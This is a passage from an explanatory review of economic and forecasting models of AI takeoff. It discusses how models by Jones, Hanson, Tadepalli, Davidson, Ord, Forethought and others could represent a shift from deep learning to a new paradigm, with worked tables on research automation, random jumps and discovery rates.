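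Economists also disagree about whether the number of possible combinations matters. Weitzman thought combinations become so numerous that the real limit is people's ability to process them. Jones replies that researchers can discard most bad combinations at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. In AI, the limit would probably be compute for experiments, since researchers have often been wrong about which designs would work. Growiec and Schumacher reject the combinatorial view because they think researchers mostly improve the latest technologies instead of trying every combination. The Yale economist Songyuan Teng asks whether recombining old ideas might crowd out fundamentally new ones. This could matter in practice if AI researchers turned out to be much better at recombination than at invention.

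### Why economies grow more smoothly than technologies

Large economies grow fairly smoothly, but individual technologies within them can still improve in large jumps. In Jones's model, luck determines how good the best recipe for each product is, but he assumes a continuous range of products and averages across all of them, which removes the randomness from the total.

For one technology that advances in the hundredfold steps from the first table, the standard deviation after five years is 2.2 OOMs. For the average of a hundred such independent technologies, it is 0.22 OOMs, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. This is less than the 0.3 OOMs for a single technology that advances in steps of 10%, so an economist who saw only the average could easily mistake a hundred very jumpy technologies for a smooth one.

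The economy as a whole can become less volatile while the fortunes of individual companies become more so. In *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate and Firm Level*, this happens when companies shift resources from general innovations, which many of them can use, to research and development that benefits mainly themselves. The economy becomes less volatile because fewer innovations affect all companies at the same time.

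Averaging across research problems does little to smooth progress in a takeoff model, because the model describes a single technology. DeepMind's argument that leaps average out across many separate problems holds for small improvements, but a new architecture affects nearly all of those problems at once. Most of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured also came from one change, the switch to the Transformer. The gains are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equal sources, by the standard measure that sums the squares of the shares. Averaging over two sources would reduce the standard deviation by only about 30%.

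### World growth as a sequence of modes

Some changes are large enough to show up even in the output of the whole world. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fits estimates of world output over two million years with a small number of exponential curves. In its simplest form, his equation is

world output = a₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/T₃)

Each term is a growth mode with its own doubling time, T. A new mode starts too small to cause a jump in output, but it grows much faster than the old mode and eventually makes up most of the total. The last column of the table, calculated from the doubling times, shows how long a mode takes to grow from 1% of output to half, assuming the older modes barely grow in the meantime.

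| Mode | Doubling time | From 1% to half of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 6,000 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 42 years |
| A new mode, if the pattern continued | 9 to 16 days | 2 to 3½ months |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. The last row assumes another increase of similar size. Hanson says only that the pattern weakly suggests a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days. He also found that industry complemented farming instead of replacing it, which made the industrial revolution more gradual than the simple sum implies, and the world economy still takes much longer than 6.3 years to double.

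Hanson's model is more useful for its shape than for its numbers, because two ratios are a very small sample and estimates of output in the distant past are largely guesswork. Its doubling times also don't apply to AI software, whose efficiency already doubles every few months. In the other models, a radical innovation usually raises the level of technology or opens up room for improvement, whereas in Hanson's it changes the growth rate, and total output barely moves until the new mode is almost as large as the old one. As with early aircraft, forecasters would have to measure the new mode separately to detect it before then.

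## Takeoff models that separate capability from efficiency

A model that uses one number for the quality of AI software assumes that some number of weak researchers is equivalent to one strong researcher. Several models published in 2026 drop this assumption. They track both which research tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them, so they can represent some shifts to new capabilities that no compute multiplier can.

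### Can more researchers replace better ones?

Jones's equation counts only the total amount of research labour, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds the implication implausible. Ho and Whitfill made the same objection with the example of copies of GPT-2, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related one about how much research can usefully happen at the same time.

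Tadepalli instead divides AI research into a fixed list of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is how much AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) had already separated these two quantities in a model of research in any field. Tadepalli adds a feedback loop in which research improves both. "Compute" in his model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what a company needs for training and experiments.

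The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of work on one holds back the whole. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited compute

research output ≤ L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is what the human staff could produce alone, and σ measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model. The table shows research output, calculated with his equations, as a multiple of L.

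| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 100 times the human staff | AI labour worth 10,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5× | 5.9× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 68× | 315× | 366× |
| 99% | 101× | 7,800× | 134,000× |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, even infinitely many AI researchers raise output less than sixfold. In the bottom left cell, a shortage of AI labour limits output, which equals the human staff plus the AI workforce. Automating the last 1% of tasks there would add nothing.

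### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli keeps Jones's equation for the level of AI technology, A, but replaces the number of researchers with this research output. As A rises, efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). He then defines two measures of returns:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI, and capability returns are r applied to the upper limit on research output. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates, so a software intelligence explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI does its own tasks at ever lower cost, but research is held back by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves fast enough, the AI workforce grows too slowly for the increasing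 number of tasks it has to cover.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth of efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth of research staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold). The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The rest is split equally among two studies of past language and vision models and the part of the gains measured by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on scale.

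That last part is only 0.09 a year, about a tenth of the other estimates. It matters because the model holds compute fixed, so gains that came from increasingly large training runs would not continue. Leaving it out would raise efficiency returns to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower them to 0.10. The lower figure is too pessimistic because it excludes the gains from designs like the Transformer, which helped even in small experiments. But the estimate is only 7% above the threshold, so a modest change in assumptions about scale could bring it below.

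Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls as a power of T. The fitted exponent is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work left to people. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

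This estimate is uncertain. The fit uses only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, the power falls to 0.52, which would lower capability returns to about 1.4. The tasks also come from METR's test suite, and AI companies may divide their time between long and short tasks quite differently.

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the other 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws, and uncertainty about its growth rate matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion,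 compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Which changes of paradigm fit the two margins?

A modeller can add a level shift to Tadepalli's model by multiplying efficiency by 100 on a chosen date. This increases AI labour without raising A, so unlike a jump in Forethought's simulation, it doesn't make further ideas harder to find. The table shows that raising AI labour from 100 to 10,000 times the human staff increases research output by only 8% if AI can do half of the tasks, but 4.6-fold if it can do 90% and 77-fold if it can do 99%. In a model that represents software with a single number, the same jump would have the same effect in all three cases.

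The model can also represent a new-capability shift. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks and has labour worth 10,000 times the human staff. A design that raised the share to 99% would multiply research output by 25. No improvement in efficiency could match that, because output can't exceed 366 times the human level while the share stays at 90%.

The modeller still has to add this shift by hand. In the equations, AI masters tasks in order of length, and the share it has mastered eventually approaches 100%. But deep learning might be unable to do some tasks at all. If those tasks made up 5% of the list, research output could never exceed about 2,200 times the human level, and capability returns would drop to zero once AI had mastered the other 95%. If the 5% included inventing new designs, people would then have to do most of the search for a successor to deep learning.

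Slope shifts fit the model less well because Tadepalli assumes that η and μ stay constant at every level of technology, and he estimates both from the deep-learning period. A successor to deep learning could change either one. Efficiency returns are so close to 1 that a design whose efficiency improved 10% more slowly could turn an explosion into a slowdown. More generally, Ord points out that whether growth explodes depends on returns over the whole path, so returns above 1 over a limited range are evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one.

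The model is also limited by its fixed task list, which contains only tasks that people can do. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count as more efficient at that task, and in the model enough mediocre choosers could match it. The objection about Radford therefore still applies within each task. Tadepalli admits this, though he finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. He also says the model is unsuited to fully automated research because it always leaves some tasks to people.

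Cunningham and colleagues separate efficiency from capability without a task list, and propose measuring directly how strongly each affects the other. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to the feedback loop between AI and better algorithms. Deep learning could therefore become superhuman at optimising code and training methods, and begin to accelerate efficiency gains, while its broader abilities stalled for lack of suitable data. Takeoff as Davidson defines it might then have barely begun.

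### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, given enough time. AI agents pick faster but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples the agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The table uses invented values, in which agents can reach half the apples and pick ten times as fast as people for the same money.

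| Spending | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |

Now suppose people have already picked 80% of the apples, evenly from all heights. Agents can clear the lower half of what remains, leaving 10% of the original apples, but adding more agents of the same kind won't help pick the rest. People can keep picking at the same proportional rate as before, so the agents have produced a single jump and no lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty expect another jump whenever a more capable model is released, although frequent releases would make overall progress look smooth.

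Cunningham and Shetty base this on how agents performed in early 2026. Over about two days, an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried roughly 700 changes to the training of a small language model and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, the changes credited to AI saved about 1% each, while the Muon optimizer, which a person invented, saved 21%. They estimate that the agents' total contribution to a well-studied problem was equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed suggests that agents can now contribute much more.

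The model becomes a feedback loop if the agents grow taller by eating the apples. Growth then sustains itself only if each extra centimetre of height brings enough new apples within reach to add at least another centimetre. If an extra centimetre gives access to ten apples and each apple adds 0.2 centimetres, the agents grow two centimetres more. If the next stretch of the tree has only three apples per centimetre, each centimetre adds just 0.6 centimetres and the agents eventually stop growing. So an explosion could start and then stall where apples are sparse, even though plenty remain higher up.

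A successor to deep learning would probably be a high apple, and picking it might uncover many low ones. Cunningham and Shetty deliberately leave this effect out of their model, in which picking one apple never changes the others. They describe apple-picking as a simplified search for the lowest point in a bumpy landscape, and conjecture that agents are good at exploring nearby ground but worse at finding distant valleys. If so, agents might use up the remaining improvements to deep learning without getting much closer to a different design.

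### Drawing breakthroughs at random

The models so far describe improvements as a smooth flow. An unfinished draft, *Pseudocode for the model*, describes a takeoff simulation that treats each experiment separately. The draft is unsigned, but its author is probably Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Its code belongs to the same GitHub account as the simulations for *AI 2027*, and *timelines takeoff ai 2027* credits Jurkovic and Lifland with the takeoff simulation in that project.

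The program first creates 10,000 possible experiments. Each has an expected efficiency multiplier and times for design, programming, running and analysis, all drawn from lognormal distributions. Ten research teams choose which experiments to run. A team with a "taste" of T looks at T random experiments and runs the one with the largest multiplier relative to the working time it takes. At each choice, a team with a taste of 100 has a 1% chance of seeing the best experiment, compared with 0.01% for a team with a taste of 1. When an experiment finishes, its multiplier raises the efficiency of AI software. Better AI then shortens every stage of later experiments except the running time.

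A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so a breakthrough is possible in principle, but its probability depends on the spread, which the draft doesn't give. The best of 10,000 draws is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. If the median experiment raises efficiency by 1% and the standard deviation is 0.1, the best one raises it by about 50%. A hundredfold improvement from the best experiment would require a standard deviation of about 1.2, but then roughly one experiment in six would cut efficiency by 70% or more. A modeller could avoid these losses by drawing the size of the gain, instead of the whole multiplier, from a lognormal distribution.

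Even a very large draw would only shift the level, because the multiplier is the same at every scale. The program creates all its experiments at the start, so a breakthrough can't open up new ones. It also assumes that teams can rank experiments by expected gain before running them, which would fail for a design that looks worse than the Transformer in small tests. Rough notes at the end of the draft evidently touch on some of these gaps. They distinguish improvements to existing tasks from those that enable a new task, and mention that a change of architecture can make earlier improvements obsolete.

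### Feedback between technologies

All these models treat AI research as a closed loop, but a new design might depend on progress in other fields, such as chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

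To test whether progress accelerates, a modeller lists how much a 1% improvement in each technology raises the rate of improvement in every technology, including itself. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, and a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Either technology alone would slow down, because 0.8 is below 1. If both improve by 1%, however, each improves 1.1% faster, so both accelerate. With more technologies or unequal effects, the number to compare with 1 is the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects.

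In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. The network could represent a successor to deep learning as a change in its links. A design that needed special chips would strengthen the link from hardware to software. Software progress would then depend more on how fast factories could adapt, which a model of software alone can't represent.

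### What should the variable measure?

When the standard equations forecast infinite growth within six years, the quantity that becomes infinite is the efficiency of AI. Ord regards this "efficiency explosion" as a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, though there is no agreed way to measure intelligence yet.

Researchers who agree on which systems are better may still disagree about how much better they are. The usual chess rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning. Computer chess has improved roughly linearly in Elo, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. No fact about the programs determines which scale is right. Growth that outpaces every exponential on one scale may therefore look ordinary on another. Growth to infinity by a definite date depends less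 on the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system stops making mistakes, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even if its success rate only rose from 99.9% to 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon has much the same property. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, but the system might still be poor at learning new skills. Effective compute could mislead in a similar way, since today's designs might fail at some tasks even with unlimited compute.

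A new paradigm might let AI do tasks that the old design couldn't. If a takeoff model measured this shift by how much compute the old design would need to match the new one, it would show an explosion, even though the new design might have improved by only an ordinary amount. Separating capability from efficiency avoids this, because the new capability would appear as a finite rise in the share of tasks AI can do.

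### Redesigning AI from scratch

A change of paradigm could also alter the generation time, which in Ord's analysis helps to determine whether growth can become infinite. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it becomes infinite after one year. If A instead increases by A² once a year, because each new generation takes a year to build, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date.

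Ord uses an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff to show how growth could reach infinity in a finite time if each generation is sufficiently shorter than the last. If digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, even though each is no bigger than the last. Ord expects that once generations could get no shorter, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential before levelling off, possibly at the limit of what neural networks can do.

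A redesign from scratch would probably lengthen at least one generation, because researchers would have to write new training software, learn how to tune the new design and discard models they could otherwise have built on. If a redesign in Solomonoff's example made the third doubling take two years instead of six months, computer speed would reach infinity after five and a half years instead of four. A few such delays would only postpone infinity. If every tenth generation needed a redesign that took at least six months, speed would never reach infinity, because every ten generations would take at least six months. Computers could still double in speed almost twenty times a year, a nearly millionfold improvement, so the delay would have much less effect in practice than in the mathematics.

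The new design could also shorten the generations that follow. On the hardware in Forethought's example, training the first AI that can automate AI research takes about four months. The brain-like design that Byrnes imagines would need 500,000 times less computation, or about 20 seconds' worth on the same chips, although a real training run could not be split across them finely enough to finish that fast. Most of the time would then go to writing and testing the next version. To represent both the slow first generation and the faster ones after it, a takeoff model cannot hold the length of a training run fixed or let it fall smoothly.

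## Ways to add a change of paradigm to a takeoff model

A modeller can allow for a new paradigm by changing a takeoff model's inputs, its equations or both. The table lists five ways to do this, from least to most ambitious.

| Method | Inputs it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wider ranges for existing parameters | A guess at how wrong each range might be | Any change partway through a run |
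| A weighted mixture of scenarios | One set of parameters per paradigm, and a weight for each | How one paradigm leads to the next |
| Random jumps in the level of software | How often jumps happen and how large they are | Changes in the slope, r or the ceiling |
| Switching between designs | A yearly chance of switching, and a full set of parameters for each design | Why the switch happens when it does |
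| A discovery rate that depends on research | How strongly the rate responds to labour and compute | Whether researchers recognise a good design when they find it |

### Wider ranges and weighted scenarios

Most takeoff models already draw their inputs from wide ranges. Forethought draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6. Widening that range to between 0.2 and 7.2 lowers the chance that progress accelerates at first only slightly, from 58% to 55%. But the chance that r is above 2.4 and the chance that it is below 0.6 each rise from 18% to 31%. Wider ranges make both very fast and very slow takeoffs more likely. But r still follows one smooth path in every run, so the model can't produce a run in which progress slows for two years and then speeds up because researchers have found something better.

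Forecasters also widen their results by hand. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo spread his forecast in both directions and kept a 6% chance that AGI would not exist by 2050. Adjustments like these, or Davidson's adjustment by eye for jumps, can cover any omission, but a reader can't tell how much of the extra width represents a new paradigm and how much represents possible mistakes in the model.

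A modeller can represent a possible change of paradigm with a mixture, simulating each scenario separately and weighting the results by how likely each scenario seems. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses a mixture to forecast AGI. It treats AI research as a series of trials, any of which might have produced AGI, and counts the trials by three rules. If each calendar year is a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. If trials depend on growth in the total number of researcher-years, the chance is 8%, and if they depend on growth in compute, it is 15%. The central case gives each rule a weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, which produces a combined forecast of 8%.

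Davidson chose the weights by intuition, then updated them on the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. If that outcome had a probability of 50% under one rule and 25% under another, equal weights would become two to one in favour of the first rule. A modeller could update weights on paradigms the same way. Suppose the initial weights are 70% on deep learning being enough and 30% on it stalling, and that a stall, if one is coming, had a 50% chance of appearing by now. Since none has appeared, the weight on deep learning being enough rises to 82%.

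The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (MTAIR) project links many such hypotheses in a network. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the part of the project on this subject, describes a model whose nodes are hypotheses and points of disagreement and whose final outputs are the likelihoods of various disasters. The software version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) accepts probability estimates. A network suits this problem better than a list of separate weights because the likelihood of a later jump depends on whether deep learning is enough.

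The average of a mixture of scenarios can mislead. If takeoff has a 70% chance of lasting 3 years and a 30% chance of lasting 17 years, the average is 7.2 years, which matches neither scenario. Reporting the scenarios separately is better.

### Random jumps in the level of software

A modeller can also let software improve in jumps that arrive at random, as in Aghion and Howitt's model of economic growth. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add such jumps to Chan and colleagues' feedback loop. Software stays at the same level until a new idea multiplies it by a fixed factor, and ideas arrive faster as software improves. They prove that the jumps don't change the condition for explosive growth, which is still that r is above 1. The jumps do make the date of the explosion uncertain.

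The table gives that date, in months from the start, for ideas of different sizes. The explosion is the point at which software becomes infinite in the equation. Every row starts at the same average pace, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months.

| Gain from each idea | Average date | Middle 90% of dates | Chance within a year | Average time left once acceleration is detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
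| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero | 10 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% | 5.6 months |
| 2× | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% | 1.7 months |
| 10× | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% | 8 days |

Larger jumps make both an early and a late explosion more likely, and they reduce the warning. The last column assumes an observer who sees every idea arrive and knows both the starting pace and how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. To tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error, this observer needs to see 130 ideas worth 1% each, or only 9 that each double the level of software. But those 9 doublings take up most of the time available. Real observers know much less, so they would have even less warning.

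The relative uncertainty of a forecast stays the same as the explosion approaches. If each idea doubles software, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected wait for the next idea, and the middle 90% of outcomes runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. These ratios are the same at the beginning and near the end. The range would be wider if the ideas varied in size but gave the same average date.

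Li and colleagues acknowledge that nothing observable corresponds directly to the size of an idea, and they present their numbers as illustrations. All the jumps in their model are level shifts, and each one makes later ideas harder to find, as in Forethought's simulation. After a tenfold jump, later ideas arrive about 2.5 times as fast. They would arrive 25 times as fast if research got no harder.

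### Switching between designs

To represent a slope shift or a new supply of easy improvements, a model has to give each design its own parameters. Forethought's equation can be adapted for this. Let X be how many times more efficient researchers have made a design since its discovery, with hardware held fixed. Let L be AI research labour as a multiple of its level at the start of the simulation. With several designs, numbered s, the equations are

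capability of design s = b_s + k_s × log₁₀(X_s)

L = 10^(capability of the best design)

growth rate of X_s = g_s × L^p × X_s^(−p/r_s)

Capability is measured in OOMs on the old design's scale. For the old design, b is 0 and k is 1, so the equations reduce to Forethought's. For a new design, b is the capability it starts with, k is how many old OOMs each of its own OOMs is worth, and g is how fast it improves at first. Each design has its own ceiling, and r_s falls to zero as the design approaches that ceiling.

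When a new design arrives, its X starts at 1, so its easy improvements are still available. L doesn't go back to 1, because the existing AI researchers can work on the new design. For example, suppose researchers have already made the old design 100,000 times more efficient. If we use Forethought's median values (p = 0.3 and r = 1.2) and ignore the ceiling, the growing difficulty of research has slowed progress on the old design by a factor of 18. If g is the same for both designs, the same researchers would improve the new one 18 times as fast.

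The modeller also needs a yearly chance of switching and a distribution for each of the new design's parameters. There is little evidence for these. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers suggests that k is about 1.4, but that is only one case, and there is nothing comparable for r or the ceiling. These equations can't represent a new-capability shift. For that, the modeller would need something like the share of research tasks that Tadepalli uses.

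In 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether his group should use a version of this method, with a percentage chance each year that a new paradigm changes the slope of METR's time-horizon trend. The published model instead uses a single curve throughout each run, either exponential or faster than exponential.

### A discovery rate that depends on research

A fixed yearly chance of switching implies that a million AI researchers would find a new paradigm no sooner than a thousand people. Olsson's growth theory suggests otherwise, since it makes changes of paradigm more frequent in the long run when there are more researchers. The modeller can replace the fixed chance with

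discovery rate = h × M^q

chance of a discovery within t years = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

M is research labour as a multiple of the human research staff, and h is the yearly rate at which people alone would find new paradigms. The exponent q measures the benefit of extra labour. The second formula applies while the rate stays constant.

Suppose human research yields a new paradigm every 20 years on average, so h is 0.05. Forethought assumes that full automation multiplies research labour by 900. If q is 0.3, the value Forethought uses for parallel labour in ordinary software research, the discovery rate rises about eightfold. If discovery depends on compute or calendar time rather than labour, q is zero and automation does not change the rate.

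| Assumption | Average wait | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human research only | 20 years | 5% | 22% |
| Automated research, eight times the rate | 2.5 years | 33% | 86% |
| Automated research, limited by compute or calendar time | 20 years | 5% | 22% |

In an intermediate case, AI researchers might have ideas at eight times the human rate but need six months to test each new design at scale. The chance of a confirmed discovery within the first year would then be 18%.

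The 33% figure is based on research labour staying at 900 times the human level. In Forethought's median run, though, labour doubles about 35 times in the first year. With q at 0.3, the discovery rate would grow another 1,450-fold during that year, and there would be an even chance of a discovery within about four months. This seems too fast. The formula has no equivalent of β, so new paradigms never get harder to find, and it lets labour compensate for any shortage of compute. A modeller who used it inside a feedback loop would need to add a limit.

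*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* contains an informal prediction of the same kind. Kokotajlo thinks that automating AI research may not require better continual learning and data efficiency, and that paradigm shifts of this sort would begin soon after automation had greatly accelerated progress. In effect, he believes that q is well above zero.

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) uses a similar equation for science as a whole. It applies Aghion and Howitt's growth formula to "paradigm-displacing discoveries" and subtracts a term for losses. The paper predicts that AI will raise the arrival rate by making discovery cheap. If each discovery doubled the quality of scientific knowledge and one arrived every 20 years, growth before losses would be 3.5% a year. If they arrived eight times as often, it would be 28%. These discoveries are level shifts, so the equation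 has the same limitation as the model of random jumps.

### When the new design starts behind, or the old one stalls

Discovering a new paradigm doesn't have to affect the best available AI immediately. In the next example, the old design gains 1 OOM a year and the new one gains 3, both measured on the old scale. The target is 6 OOMs above today's level. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rates stay constant and AI research doesn't speed them up.

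| Case | New design discovered | New design overtakes the old | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design only | – | – | Year 6 |
| New design starts level | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 3.3 |
| New design starts 3 OOMs behind | Year 2 | Year 3.5 | Year 4.3 |
| Old design stalls in year 3, average search of 2.5 years | Year 5.5 | Year 6.5 | Year 7.5 |
| Old design stalls in year 3, average search of 20 years | Year 23 | Year 24 | Year 25 |

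Starting 3 OOMs behind delays the target by only one year. But for a year and a half after the discovery, the best available AI keeps improving at the old rate. The pace then triples, and the target is reached ten months later. In the equations for switching between designs, L depends on the best design, so the old AI would also help improve the new one, which could shorten that year and a half.

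Researchers might also give up on a design that at first performs worse than existing ones. If they abandoned three out of four promising designs after disappointing early tests, the effective discovery rate in the automated case would fall by three quarters, and the chance of a successful discovery within a year would fall from 33% to about 10%.

The last two rows also assume that the new design starts 3 OOMs behind. They differ only in how long the search takes, which could depend on where the old design stalls. If deep learning stalls just after it automates AI research, the search may take 2.5 years on average. If it stalls just before, people have to do much of the searching, and the average may be closer to 20 years. A small difference in the old design's capability could therefore move the target by more than 17 years, an effect that a model with a fixed date for the next paradigm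 can't represent.

A long search might also make the eventual takeoff faster, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. If the compute available for training doubled every year, it would grow a millionfold in 20 years. A new design that gained one old OOM from each tenfold increase in compute would then start at the target instead of 6 OOMs below it. Kokotajlo's group's model tends to combine early automation with a fast takeoff, but he suspects that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much compute would have accumulated.

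### Does an unknown parameter add false precision?

Nobody has measured h or q, and putting them into an equation could make guesses look like findings. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors* met this objection. His forecast depends most on the probability that the first trial would have produced AGI, which he puts at 1 in 300 when a trial is a calendar year. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains the method, argues that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone give it a probability, and calls the assumption "useless".

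The estimated chance of a new paradigm also depends on how the modeller defines one. After n years of failure, Davidson's preferred formula puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(300 + n). Suppose a modeller replaces the 300 with 20 and starts counting at AlexNet's victory in 2012. If no new paradigm has appeared in the 14 years since, the chance for the next year is 1 in 34, or about 3%. If the Transformer counts as a new paradigm, the chance is 2 in 34, or about 6%.

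The usual reply is that leaving the parameter out is also a guess, because it sets the discovery rate to zero. Some forecasters, including Forethought, make this assumption openly. The main scenario of International Futures, a computer model of long-term global development, assumes "no major paradigm shifts", according to the Pardee Center's *Modeling AI* (2024). This is honest, and it can be useful for studying what would happen if present trends continued. It becomes a problem when people quote the results as overall probabilities.

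The reply is persuasive about h, since a rate of zero is harder to defend than almost any small positive rate, but less so about q, because the choice of equation can matter more than the number in it. Ord similarly points out that in the standard equation, where software improves in proportion to a power of its current level, any growth that stays faster than exponential becomes infinite in finite time. If software instead improves in proportion to A × log(A), where A is its current level, growth still overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite.

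The discovery rate has a similar ambiguity. It could be proportional to 1 + ln(M) instead of M^0.3. Both formulas imply a roughly eightfold increase when labour rises 900-fold, so evidence from that point could not distinguish them. After another 35 doublings of labour, the rate is 32 times the human rate under the logarithmic formula and 11,000 times under the power law. Over Forethought's median first year, the chance of a discovery is about 65% with the logarithmic formula and practically 100% with the power law.

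A modeller can still learn something without choosing a value for the rate at which new paradigms are discovered. Forethought gives about a 20% chance that ten years of AI progress will happen within one year. If we generously assume that any new paradigm discovered during that year would produce such a leap, a 5% chance of discovery would raise the 20% to 24%, and a 33% chance would raise it to 46%. The total would reach 50% if researchers found a new paradigm about once every two years. People who disagree about the exact rate may still agree on whether it is higher or lower than that.
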